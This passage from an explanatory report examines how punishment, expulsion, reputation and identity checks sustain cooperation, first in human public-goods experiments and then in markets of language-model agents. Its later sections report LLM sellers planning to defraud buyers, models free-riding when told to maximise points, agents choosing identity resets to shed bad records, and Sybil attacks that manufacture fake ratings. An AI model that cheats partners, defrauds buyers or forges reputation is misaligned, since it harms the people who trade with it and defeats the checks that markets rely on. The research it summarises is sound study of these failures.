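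The price of punishment differed slightly from the example. Each point assigned to a member cut that member's income for the round by 10 per cent. One point cost the punisher 1 token and ten points cost 30. If each of the other three members gave one point to a free-rider with 44 tokens, the free-rider lost 13.2 tokens, more than it had gained by withholding. Fines could not reduce a player's income from the project below zero.

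Some groups stayed together for all ten rounds. In other sessions, the computer drew new groups before every round from the 24 people present. Members saw what each of the others had contributed, but the screen listed them in a random order. Even in the fixed groups, nobody could tell which of the others had withheld tokens in an earlier round, so every player in effect had a new name each round.

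| Average contribution (of 20 tokens) | Without punishment | With punishment | Last round, without | Last round, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New groups each round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Players in Fehr and Gächter's experiment knew which round was the last, so threats about the future could not influence them in that round. Yet 82.5 per cent of the people in fixed groups contributed everything they had in the last round with punishment. A fine is therefore one of the few informal sanctions that can still affect an agent launched for a single job. Fehr and Gächter also ran sessions in which no two people met twice, and contributions there did not differ significantly from those in the randomly drawn groups.

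Punishment reduces the income of both the punisher and the punished, however. In the first round, groups that could punish earned roughly 40 per cent less than groups that could not. Punishment raised earnings in fixed groups from the fourth round, but in newly drawn groups only from the ninth. By the tenth round the gains were about 20 per cent for fixed groups and 10 per cent for newly drawn ones. A group that lasts only three or four rounds may therefore lose income to punishment and break up before it benefits.

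The effect of punishment on a group's overall earnings varies widely with the circumstances. Alsobay and Rand (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, ran 360 versions of the game with 7,100 participants, varying 14 features. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on earnings ranged from a gain of 43 per cent to a loss of 44 per cent. Punishment was more effective in longer games, by an amount that depended on whether members could communicate.

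Fehr and Gächter attribute the willingness to punish to anger. In a questionnaire, people imagined meeting somebody who had put in 2 when the others had put in between 14 and 18, and rated their negative feelings towards that person at 5.7 on average on a scale from 1 to 7. An agent built to maximise its operator's profit need not have this motive, and the operator would rather have other people's agents do the punishing. Language models may have picked up some of the human habit, but a group can't assume they have.

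### Revenge, wrong targets and hidden offenders

In the experiments described so far, people who were punished could not retaliate. The economist Nikos Nikiforakis repeated Fehr and Gächter's design but added a stage in which people could punish those who had punished them. Contributions then fell steadily towards zero in both fixed and changing groups, about as fast as when nobody could punish.

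When names are easy to replace, punishers can avoid retaliation by discarding theirs, but this protects spiteful punishers equally well. Some players in Fehr and Gächter's experiment fined people who had contributed more than average. Questionnaire answers suggested several reasons, including error, a wish to end up ahead of the others, and revenge by players who assumed that the high contributors had fined them in the previous round. Because the names were shuffled, players seeking revenge could easily fine the wrong person.

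The position paper *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* lists such cascades of punishment among the likely failures of groups of AI agents. It argues that agent societies need rules that make sanctions proportional and reversible, not just more sanctions. Reversibility also helps when names are free, because an offender whose name returns to good standing after it pays a fine has no reason to discard that name. If the group keeps a mark on the record even after the fine is paid, the offender may as well pay and start again under a new name.

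If a group can't tell who withheld tokens, it can't target fines at free-riders. A group that detects free-riders only some of the time can compensate with larger fines, but it can't take more than the offender holds. In the four-member game, a free-rider gains 12 tokens and has 44, so even a fine of all 44 deters free-riding only if the chance of detection is at least 27 per cent.

Members of large groups may have more trouble watching each other. Carpenter (2006), in *Punishing free-riders*, tested the effect of group size separately from this problem, using groups of five and ten. The larger groups contributed at least as much as the smaller ones, because free-riders in them received almost as much punishment. Contributions dropped when it was harder for members to see what the others had done.

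Monitoring need not get harder as a group grows, because the number of watchers grows too. If each member can watch only three others, an average of three members watch each free-rider, whether the group has ten members or ten thousand. If members choose at random whom to watch, about 5 per cent of a large group goes unwatched in any round. A rota would close that gap, and agents could run one easily, provided that the register shows what each member contributed.

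*Group size effect on cooperation in social dilemmas* (2014) reports that larger groups contributed no less even without punishment, as in the common-fund experiment that Bigoni and colleagues cite. People contributed more in groups of 40 than in groups of 4, but larger groups cooperated less in a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

### Choosing a group that punishes

If members can move freely, we might expect free-riders to avoid any group that fines them. In 2006 the economists Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach tested whether groups that punish would empty out, but their study had only 84 participants. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated it with the same software and instructions on 1,008 people in seven European cities (*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*).

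Twelve people played 30 rounds. At the start of each round, everyone chose between a community with sanctions and one without. They then played a public goods game with the others in their community, and the project multiplied contributions by 1.6. Afterwards everyone received another 20 tokens. In the community with sanctions, members could spend these on one another, and each token spent either gave the recipient one token or took three away. As in Fehr and Gächter's design, nobody could recognise anyone from one round to the next.

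In the original study, 37 per cent of participants chose the community with sanctions in the first round and 93 per cent chose it in the last. The replication met its criteria for success in five of the seven cities. In the other two, Oxford and Warsaw, the results were in the same direction but weaker. The table shows the last round in the original study and in three of the cities.

| | Chose sanctions | Contribution, with / without sanctions | Income, with / without sanctions |
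|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 93% | 19.3 / 3.2 | 51.4 / 41.9 |
| Zurich | 97% | 19.8 / 2.0 | 50.1 / 41.2 |
| Warsaw | 83% | 18.0 / 2.4 | 45.8 / 41.4 |
| Oxford | 64% | 14.4 / 2.2 | 42.6 / 41.3 |

In the original study, only about 22 per cent of high contributors in the community with sanctions punished low contributors. At that rate, in a community of eleven full contributors and one free-rider, two or three contributors would punish the free-rider, and each would need to spend only two or three tokens to cancel its gain. A minority of punishers can therefore be enough if the price is low. Lo Iacono and colleagues note that nobody knows how expensive sanctions can become, or how large the population can grow, before the advantage disappears.

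Before the fifth round, people in the community with sanctions earned less than people in the community without them, both in the original study and in all seven cities. In Valencia, they did not earn clearly more until after the tenth round. An operator whose agent would stay for only four rounds would have done better to send it to the community without sanctions.

Free exit did little harm in this experiment because people could not leave before being fined. The experimenters also gave each person 1,000 tokens at the start to prevent bankruptcy, so a free-rider who gained about 17 tokens by withholding had far more than that for the group to take in fines. An agent that keeps its account almost empty would have little for the group to take.

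### Why punishment might survive

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, asked in 1992 how people willing to punish could compete with people who leave it to others. In one of their answers, punishers can persist as a minority if a single member gains more from the group's cooperation than they spend on forcing everyone else to cooperate. In the game above, a lone punisher in the group of 100 would spend about 650 tokens to punish the 99 others and gain about 32 per round. It would need around 21 rounds to recover the tokens it spent, so this answer suits small groups or long memberships.

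Their other answer works in groups of any size. Members punish free-riders and anyone who fails to punish. Once nearly everyone does this, a member loses more by failing to punish than it saves. But the same mechanism can enforce any rule, including harmful ones. A group of selling agents could use it against any seller that lowered its prices. It also requires members to know who failed to punish, and when names are free, they must impose that penalty immediately too.

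Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025), in *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*, point out that rules for punishing non-punishers can create an endless chain, since somebody must also punish those who don't punish the non-punishers. One way to end the chain is for members to pay into an enforcement fund before the game starts. The group can then see who hasn't paid even if nobody has cheated yet.

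In a 2007 model by Christoph Hauert and colleagues, cooperation backed by punishment became established more easily when the project was voluntary than when it was compulsory. Members could skip the voluntary project and take a small, safe income instead. When free-riders dominate, the project yields little and most members stay out. Those who remain play in very small groups, where contributors can get back more than they put in. If the project triples all contributions and splits them equally, for example, each token returns 1.5 to its contributor in a pair but only 0.6 in a group of five. Contributors then come back, some of them punishers, and the punishers can spread before free-riders do.

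Being free to leave differs from being free to cheat and come back. Someone who leaves in Hauert's model gives up the benefits of the project, but an operator that renames its agent is back in the project by the next round.

### Voting members out

Members who expel someone give up little by doing so, and the penalty can be severe. In the four-member game, a member expelled from a fully cooperating group earns 20 tokens per round instead of 32. If one member in ten leaves each round anyway, a permanently expelled offender loses 108 tokens on average, nine times the 12 it gained by withholding.

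The threat of expulsion can work even on selfish players. Fehr and Gächter cite a model by Jack Hirshleifer and Eric Rasmusen in which members can shut out those who don't cooperate. Cooperation lasts in every round except the final one, when there are no later rounds to exclude anyone from.

In an experiment that Matthias Cinyabuguma, Talbot Page and Louis Putterman published in 2005, members of a group could expel one another by majority vote. Expelled players could not return, and they continued in a separate group with fewer tokens. Contributions rose to nearly 100 per cent of members' tokens, and the groups earned more than comparable groups without a vote.

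If expelled members could have returned at once under a new name, expulsion would have cost them nothing instead of 108 tokens, and an offender would have earned 44 in every round. If every newcomer must wait one round before joining, a returning cheat loses 10.8 tokens on average, slightly less than the 12 it gains by cheating. A two-round wait costs it 20.5, which is enough to make cheating unprofitable. But honest newcomers have to wait too. With an expected stay of ten rounds, the two-round wait costs them about 19 per cent of the value of membership, and nobody receives what they lose.

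Shaming works on people partly because they care what others think of them, but the operator behind a nameless agent may never learn that the agent was shamed.

### Learning agents that can punish

Dasgupta and Musolesi simulated programs that learned by trial and error to play the prisoner's dilemma and to punish. They ran each population of five agents for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds and repeated the simulation twenty times. In some versions, agents chose their partners by reputation, a public score that rose by 1 for cooperating and fell by 1 for defecting. It also rose by 2 for punishing a defector and fell by 3 for punishing a cooperator.

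Punishers lost 10 points for each punishment and their targets lost only 3, a far worse trade for the punisher than in the experiments with people. To offset this, the simulation gave agents a bounty for punishing a defector. With a bounty of 7, punishers still lost 3 points, and no population learned to punish. All of them ended in defection, even when agents could choose partners by reputation. With a bounty of 12, punishers gained 2 points, and every kind of population learned to cooperate.

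The results depend heavily on who pays the bounty, because the target's fine covers only a quarter of it and the simulation supplied the rest from outside. In a market, members or a platform would have to fund it. The bounty also has to stay below 13, the punisher's cost plus the fine, or an operator could make money by having one of its agents punish another.

The results also depended on who did the punishing. Agents that punished their own partners spent a long time punishing cooperators, which discouraged cooperation until about episode 350. When agents outside a deal did the punishing, cooperation rose sooner and ended slightly higher. Cooperation rose fastest and highest when both partners and outsiders could punish, but these populations earned the least, because they never stopped punishing cooperators and had twice as many chances to do so. Populations in which agents punished only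 their own partners earned the most, and they eventually punished rarely and almost always for defecting.

Partner choice raised cooperation a little when agents punished their own partners, and slowed learning slightly when third parties punished. Populations slid into defection when agents could see the reputation of the agent they might punish. Population size made little difference in tests with 5 to 30 agents.

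Every agent in these simulations kept one identity throughout and had a complete and accurate reputation score, so the simulations don't test what happens when agents can start over under a new identity. But one version comes close to a market where new identities are free. Agents met partners at random, saw no reputation scores, and decided whether to punish based on what had just happened between them. They still learned to cooperate, because the bounty made punishment profitable and the fine took effect immediately.

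## How language-model agents respond to reputation and sanctions

The theory of ratings, dues and fines assumes that agents work out what benefits them most and do it. People only partly fit this assumption. For example, some of Wibral's sellers paid buyers back in the last round, when honesty could no longer earn them anything. Agents that run on language models may depart from it in other ways, because they pick up habits from human writing and their operators give them written instructions about what to aim for.

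*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) was an early test. Agents could give up something to help one another, and each could see what its partner had done in the previous round and with whom. The more successful agents shaped the next generation, and various norms emerged. Each society consisted of copies of a single model, whereas agents in a market come from many developers, but later experiments have mixed models.

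### Six models and four dilemmas

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of supporting cooperation, using the same models and games for each. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning before it answers. The prompts told every model to maximise its own points. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in total.

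One of the four games was the prisoner's dilemma, with 1 added to each of Friedman and Resnick's payoffs. Another was a public goods game for three players, in which each point contributed gave every player half a point. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the proceeds. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers differ, the player with the lower number receives that number plus 2 and the other receives the lower number minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other.

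The models played each game once with no support, and then with one of these additions:

- **Repeated play.** The same players meet again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round, and they see the last three rounds.
- **A plain record.** Partners change every round, but each player sees its partner's recent deals.
- **A nested record.** Each player also sees the earlier deals of its partner's former partners, and of their partners.
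- **A mediator.** Players can let a program move for them. The program might cooperate if both players delegate to it and defect if only one does, so nobody gains by staying out.
- **A contract.** Players can sign an agreement that attaches payments to moves. If a defector in the prisoner's dilemma has to pay its partner 2 points, cooperating is better whatever the partner does.

The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them. The table rescales every payoff so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

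| | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.072 |
| Nested record | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.227 |
| Plain record | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.321 |
| Repeated play | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.587 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.695 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.801 |

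Records helped a good deal in the trust game but did slightly worse than no support in the traveller's dilemma. The plain record beat the nested one in all four games. But when Tewolde and colleagues varied the length of the record and the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma, the nested record did better in two of the five settings.

Another simulation modelled operators switching to the models that earn the most. It starts with equal shares of the six models and repeatedly raises the share of those that do well against the current mix. Without repeated play, a mediator or contracts, the average fell from 0.072 to 0.021, because GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, lost share to the others. The average rose to 0.992 with repeated play, 1.000 with a mediator and 0.999 with contracts. Models that handled these arrangements badly lost share, and the remaining models cooperated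 with one another.

There is no such figure for either kind of record, because the simulation requires each model's earnings against each other model. When partners keep changing, a model's earnings depend on all its past partners and on their past partners. So it remains open whether competition among operators would improve cooperation based on reputation or destroy it.

The mediator and the contract both work within a single deal, so agents don't need to know their partners' histories, and an agent with a new identity can use them as well as an established one. However, the experimenters' software carried out every delegated move and collected every payment. An open market would need another way to collect payments from defectors.

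### Why records helped so little

The models cooperated only about 41 per cent of the time with the plain record, although it should have been enough, at least in the prisoner's dilemma. The record gave each deal's moves and points, so a reader could tell what both sides did. Clark and colleagues found this kind of record sufficient for cooperation when members stay long and errors are rare. Deterrence was also strong enough. A defector gained 1 point but lost 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 points on average if later partners refused to cooperate for the three rounds that the defection stayed visible.

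The models also cooperated less when another round was more likely, although in theory a longer future makes a good reputation worth more. With a plain record, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was 54 per cent when the chance of another round was 70 per cent, 41 per cent when it was 80 and 32 per cent when it was 90. The scoring may explain part of this. Every run lasted 15 rounds, and the score weighted each round by its chance of happening, so a higher chance of continuing gives later rounds more weight. If cooperation declines over the rounds, raising that chance lowers the score even when the models behave no differently.

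The results most relevant to disposable identities are about how the models treated partners with different histories. The models punished bad records, defecting 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history.

To deter cheats from changing names, partners have to cooperate more with an agent that has a good record than with one that has no record. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, a partner's cooperation is worth 2 points to the player who receives it, and cheating gains 1. If a cheat can take a new name and regain full standing after one round, the gap in cooperation rates has to be at least 62.5 percentage points, because 2 × 0.8 × 0.625 = 1, where 0.8 is the weight on the next round. If partners instead favour the empty record, a new name is worth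 more than a good record ($V_{\text{new}} > V_{\text{good}}$), so a cheat gains from both the cheating and the new name. Even an honest agent would do better to discard its good record. Wibral's buyers did send established sellers more than new ones, but not by enough to deter cheating.

This finding is weakened by the fact that all the agents in CoopEval started at the same time. The only partners without a history were those in the first round, and no newcomer ever met a veteran. The models may have cooperated more in that round because nobody had cheated them yet, not because they preferred partners with an empty record. A market that admits newcomers halfway through, as Wibral's did, could separate these explanations. First-round cooperation was also limited in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, where every model except the two versions of Gemini free-rode or undercut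 its partners 50 to 100 per cent of the time.

The models' written reasoning gives some idea of what went wrong. With records available, 58 per cent of their explanations mentioned uncertainty about what the other players intended, far more than under any other arrangement. Hardly any mentioned returning a favour. Tewolde suggests that contracts are easier to understand because the models can read the new payoffs directly, whereas they have to interpret a history. Under Friedman and Resnick's rule, everyone knows when a defection is a justified punishment. The models had no way to agree on this and had to guess. Tewolde cautions that a design with an explicit shared rule might rank higher.

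Records can also fail because buyers ignore them. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulates markets for expert services, in which the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. Buyers entered the market whenever prices were low enough and ignored the sellers' incentives. Sellers planned to defraud them, and repeated dealings did little to change these plans. Reputation had mixed effects on honesty, and the benefits of institutions such as reputation were less stable than in experiments with people. In Nowak and Sigmund's condition, the share of partners who know the record, $q$, can be 1 even when almost none of them act on it.

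### Gossip and the choice to cut ties

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) report a more encouraging result with the RepuNet system in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*. After each encounter, an agent writes a short assessment of its partner, with a score between −1 and 1, and another of how others probably see the agent itself. It can share its opinion of the partner with others as gossip, and it decides whether to keep or drop the partner as a contact.

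Ren and colleagues tested groups of 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini, some with a cooperative personality and some with a selfish one. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, chose whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme, and played a game in which a trustee could break its promise to share an investor's profit. The table gives the final cooperation rates and the effects of removing parts of the system.

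| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy programme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Without assessments | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Without either | 9% | 19% | 17% |

The agents did nearly as well without gossip, when they judged others only by their own dealings with them. This is to be expected in a group of 20, where agents soon meet most of the others. They would need gossip far more in a market of thousands, but about 90 per cent of the gossip in the energy programme was positive, and gossip that is mostly praise gives little warning about cheats.

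RepuNet's agents cooperated 93 per cent of the time, while CoopEval's managed only 41 per cent with a plain record. The main reason is probably that RepuNet's agents could choose their partners. Cooperative agents formed dense clusters and left the defectors isolated, much like the honest members in Aktipis's simulations. Within a cluster the same agents keep meeting, so RepuNet is closer to repeated play, where CoopEval's models reached 77 per cent. RepuNet's agents also received a verdict on each partner in plain words and didn't have to interpret a list of moves.

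RepuNet regularly asks every agent to consider how others see it, which Ren and colleagues intended to keep agents behaving well. The design therefore also can't exclude the possibility that a model cooperates because of the reminder, even if it would lose nothing by defecting. One could test this explanation by giving some agents the reminders while their partners know nothing of their conduct.

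The agents kept their names throughout. If they could change them, a defector that had lost all its contacts could take a new name and be back where every agent began, with no ties. Clusters would offer some protection, because their members already have partners they trust and needn't deal with strangers, but they would have to turn away honest newcomers as well.

### Models that choose whether to punish

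In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave language models the choice that Lo Iacono and colleagues gave people, between a group with sanctions and one without. Seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds with the same payoffs as in the human study, where a player could spend one token to reward another player with one token or fine them three. As in that study, players could not recognise one another from one round to the next.

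The table shows some of the models and the people in the original study. People's choice of group is from the final round.

| | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Contributed 5 or less | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% | – | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 |
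| o3-mini (medium) | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |

The last three are reasoning models, and they contributed less than the others. Contributions in groups of o1-mini fell to zero. The model wrote in its explanations that nobody could enforce contributions in the group without sanctions, so giving nothing would earn the most. This is correct self-interested reasoning. Groups of o3-mini at its medium setting kept contributing about half their tokens whatever happened. The result for o1-preview comes from a single run, compared with five for most models.

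Whether a model reasons may no longer predict whether it free-rides. When Tewolde and colleagues tested newer models without any support for cooperation, the ones that answered without reasoning defected as consistently as the ones that reasoned. They speculate that developers now train all their models on text produced by reasoning models. Whatever the cause, an operator can't rely on a current model to contribute out of goodwill. But sanctions should, in theory, work on a model that follows its payoffs, and CoopEval's models did cooperate when a contract gave them a higher payoff for doing so.

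Every language model rewarded others more often than it punished them, whereas people did the reverse. In a group of seven, a member gains about 15.4 tokens by withholding 20. Five or six punishment tokens cancel that gain, and no one needs to spend any when everyone contributes. To achieve the same with rewards, the others have to give each contributor about 15 tokens in every round and give free-riders none. These transfers don't change the group's total, but each member can gain by keeping its own tokens.

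Punishment could also reduce earnings. Members of GPT-4o mini's groups contributed 14.9 tokens on average, which should have raised their income from 40 tokens, the amount they earn if nobody contributes, to about 49, but they earned 41.4. Since punishments destroy tokens and rewards don't, punishment must have wiped out most of the gain. Alsobay and Rand found the same danger among people.

Both methods take effect within the round, so they don't depend on lasting identities. Groups of Llama agents reached almost full cooperation this way without reputations, though with only seven agents, all running the same model.

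### Agents that can drop a bad record

In the experiments above, no agent could leave and return under a new name. Lei and colleagues gave GPT-4o sellers that option in a simulated market. From a certain round on, a seller could choose an action that the prompt described as refreshing its brand reputation and re-entering the market. The instructions allowed one action per round, so re-entering apparently meant giving up that round's sales.

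Lei and colleagues mention strategic re-entry among the behaviour they observed, but the 63.4 per cent figure for identity resets comes from answers to a hypothetical question. Every round, the experimenters told each seller, whatever its actual record, that its past fraud had earned it many bad reviews, which made it very hard to attract buyers. They then asked whether it would like to start again with a clean record. Given that premise, yes is the obvious answer. In the market itself a reset was pointless, because ratings had no effect on sales.

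The sellers' answers also differed from their actions. Their plans to cheat before leaving were likewise answers to a question about an imagined final round. When asked about the opening rounds, before buyers could see any history, sellers chose to exploit buyers 43.4 per cent of the time. In actual sales with ratings as the only check, they cheated less, in about 46 of the 357 sales per run, or 13 per cent. Lei and colleagues calculate that sellers who simply maximised profit would have cheated in every sale from the first round. The prompt had told sellers that a better rating might attract more buyers, and many seem to have protected a reputation that was worth nothing.

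A language model may respond to the idea of a reputation as well as to its value. That can help a market, since ratings then deter some cheating that incentives alone wouldn't. But the effect may be weaker in newer models. Of the six models in CoopEval, only GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most of the one-off games, and the simulated competition drove it out.

In *SODE* (2026), five agents play repeated matches without ever learning who their partner is, and see only totals of how often others cooperated before. Every agent in effect gets a new name for each match. A market where agents can change names freely lies between this design and CoopEval's, because some agents keep their names while others don't, and honest agents have an incentive to distinguish themselves.

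The most useful missing experiment would repeat Wibral's with language models as the buyers and sellers. Some sellers would arrive late, and any seller could erase its ratings for free. The experiment would show how much models trust a new name once they have learned that most new names belong to returning cheats, and whether they impose anything like dues on newcomers. It should also use more agents than RepuNet and Lei and colleagues' market, which had 20 each. Work on bigger groups has begun, and *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) cites a study by Ariel Flint and colleagues of group-size effects among language models.

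### How far the experiments carry over

None of these agents earned or lost anything. Their prompts listed how many points each move was worth and often included an instruction to collect as many as possible. CoopEval therefore measures how well models carry out an instruction to be selfish. The instruction strongly affects how agents behave. When Erlei and Meub told their sellers to care about fairness or about everyone's total gain, nearly all the fraud disappeared. An operator who profits from fraud would write a different instruction, and that operator's agents would compete with the fair ones for business.

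A seller may also be honest only because the prompt explains that cheating lowers its rating and that ratings bring sales. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) avoids this by telling sellers that reputation affects sales but not that false claims lower reputation. The sellers have to learn that link from the penalties.

Models' training data also includes discussions of these games. Tewolde and colleagues gave the moves neutral labels, yet in one explanation Gemini identified "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma" from the payoffs alone. A model that recognises the game may reproduce the textbook answer, which is to defect in a single round and reciprocate in repeated ones. The researchers suspect that familiarity helped their models in the prisoner's dilemma. But the models did even better in the trust game, with repeated play and with records, although as far as the researchers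 know nobody had tried that version on AI agents before, so familiarity is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Small changes of wording seem to have affected results less than one might fear, at least where experimenters checked. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the payoffs and retold their game as a story, groups of Llama-3.3-70B agents still cooperated, while cooperation among o1-mini agents still broke down. Ren and colleagues used similar prompts in three different settings and found the same pattern in each. These checks cover only a few models, most of which are now old. Even CoopEval's newest models date from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

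In a related experiment, Tewolde reports that models generally cooperated more when told that their partner tended to make similar decisions. It made little difference whether the similarity score came from a meaningful test or was an arbitrary number. If models treat reputation scores the same way, they will trust a high score even when it has no basis.

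## One owner, many identities: manufactured reputation

Resetting an identity can only remove a bad record. An operator that runs several identities at once can also create good records by having them rate one another, and can use them to give competitors bad ratings.

Suppose that forging a veteran's record costs an operator $C$. After cheating, it can pay $F$ for a new identity and $C$ for the forged record, and be back where it started. Cheating never costs it more than that, so honesty is the better policy only if

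$$g \le F + C.$$

The condition no longer depends on the value of a good name, so longer memberships and better business no longer deter cheating. Heavier dues don't deter it either if a cheater can use a forged record to skip them. Forged bad ratings make things worse, because an honest agent that expects them has less to gain from protecting its name.

### Counting people by their names

Ten good ratings are better evidence than one only if they come from different people. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asked whether the members of an open network can ever be sure that different identities belong to different people. He was concerned with networks that store copies of a file on several members' computers, so that the file survives if one member fails or turns hostile. If a single operator holds all the copies under different names, the copies give no protection.

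His model favors honest members by assuming that every message arrives and nobody can forge anybody else's signature. But members know each other only through messages. To find out whether two names belong to different operators, a member has to ask an authority it trusts, test the names itself or rely on what other members say.

A useful test is a task, such as a hard puzzle, that a computer can complete once but not twice in the time allowed. Since the weakest honest member has to be able to pass, an operator with 1,000 times as much computing power can pass as 1,000 members. If the tests don't all happen at the same moment, even one weak computer can solve the puzzles one after another and create any number of identities.

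It is no safer for everyone to accept any name that ten accepted members vouch for. An operator that gets ten names accepted can then have them vouch for as many more as it likes. If members run their tests at different times, even an operator with one weak computer can show a different name to each group of ten. With 1,000 honest members, it would get 100 names accepted.

Douceur concluded that members can't rule out such attacks without a central authority, unless they all have nearly equal resources and all test each other at once. He considered that unrealistic for large networks. Operators of AI agents range from hobbyists with a laptop to companies with data centres, so their resources are far from equal. The authority is sometimes easy to overlook, as when a network treats every internet address as a separate member and so relies on the organisations that hand out addresses.

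The argument applies to any sanction that depends on how many identities support it. In a group that expels members by majority vote, an operator with enough identities could expel the honest members.

### Copying the network

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no formula for combining ratings can stop an owner from manufacturing reputation with extra identities if the formula treats all names alike. Such formulas are called symmetric because, as Traupman explains, their scores stay the same when somebody relabels the members. Counting good ratings is symmetric, and so is PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, in which a link counts for more if it comes from a page that other pages link to heavily.

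A small example shows why symmetric measures fail. Agents A, C and D have each given B a good rating, and B has given one to A. Nobody has rated C or D. D's operator now creates four more identities, A*, B*, C* and D*, and has them rate each other in the same pattern.

| Original agent | Good ratings from | Copy | Good ratings from |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | A, C, D | B* | A*, C*, D* |
| A | B | A* | B* |
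| C | nobody | C* | nobody |
| D | nobody | D* | nobody |

The two halves are identical, so any symmetric measure must give B* the same score as B. By adding four new names and four ratings, D's operator has moved from the bottom of the ranking to a tie for first. An outsider can see that no ratings connect the two halves but can't tell which half is real. The trick works on a network of any size and against any symmetric measure, except one that gives everybody the same score, which is useless to a buyer.

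The operator doesn't need to copy everything. Loiseau's lecture slides *Network Economics* (2016) give a stronger version of the theorem, which says that no symmetric measure can protect its ranking even if the operator can add only one identity.

### Measuring trust from the buyer's side

A buyer knows which identity is its own and which others it has dealt with, so it can measure trust outwards from itself. That measure is not symmetric, because it treats the buyer's identity differently from the others.

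Bazaar, a system by Post, Shah and Mislove for online marketplaces, measures a buyer's trust in a seller using a method for working out how much water a network of pipes can carry. Each pipe joins two members, and its width is the value of their successful trades. The buyer's trust in the seller is the most that could flow from the buyer to the seller through all the pipes together.

Suppose a buyer has completed 10 dollars' worth of trade with A, and A has completed 3 dollars' worth with D. The buyer's trust in D is 3. D's operator then creates 1,000 identities, each reporting a million dollars of trade with D. The buyer's trust in D stays at 3, because any trust that flows from the buyer to D or its fake partners has to pass through the 3-dollar link between A and D. Fake accounts can't raise trust in an operator beyond what its real links allow.

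The operator can still lower other members' scores. Suppose the buyer's trust in D is 5 and its trust in a rival is 7, of which 4 flows through D. If D withdraws its record of trading with the rival, the rival drops to 3 and D overtakes it. Loiseau lists an alternative, PathRank, which prevents this. It ranks members by the shortest chain of trust from the buyer to them. A rival whose shortest chain runs through D is already further from the buyer than D, so D can only harm members that rank below it.

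A score of 3 may also be worth far more than 3 dollars to a cheat. If all 1,000 fake identities inherit D's score and the buyer risks 3 dollars on each, the operator can take 3,000 dollars. To prevent this, each use of trust has to reduce the amount left. *A Sybilproof Indirect Reciprocity Mechanism for Peer-to-Peer Networks* does this for file sharing by treating past contributions as credit. When a member spends credit through a chain of others, the system subtracts the amount from every link in the chain. Extra identities then only divide the same credit.

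This protection puts newcomers at a disadvantage. An honest seller with no links to the buyer scores 0, just as a fake does. In a market full of one-off purchases, a buyer may find no chain to most sellers. In *MeritRank*, Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) propose discounting trust from distant members as a compromise. This limits what fake identities can gain but doesn't rule out the attack, and it also lowers honest members' scores.

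Real links must also be hard to get. If buyers praised sellers as readily as Ren and colleagues' agents praised one another, a cheat could get as many links as it wanted. Measuring links by the money honest members have spent makes them harder to get, because an operator then has to deliver 3 dollars' worth of service to earn a trust of 3.

### Ratings on the ERC-8004 registry

Most agent markets do not measure trust this way. ERC-8004 is the best-documented example of a public record that anyone can write to. It runs on several blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single party can alter. Xiong and colleagues collected every ERC-8004 registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May.

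An owner registers an agent by sending a request to a program on the blockchain, which issues a numbered token. Whoever holds the token owns the identity, so an owner can sell it. The token can link to a file that describes the agent and lists its services, but the owner may leave the link blank.

Any account can then rate the agent, except those of its owner and authorised operators. A rating consists of a number and up to two labels for what the number measures. The reviewer need not have bought anything. A buyer can ask the registry for the average rating from a list of reviewers, but has to choose the reviewers. ERC-8004's designers warned that an average over all reviewers is open to Sybil attacks, and expected other services to work out which reviewers deserve trust. Xiong and colleagues found that these services did not yet exist. A third part of the design, for independent checks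 of agents' work, was not yet running on any of the three chains.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
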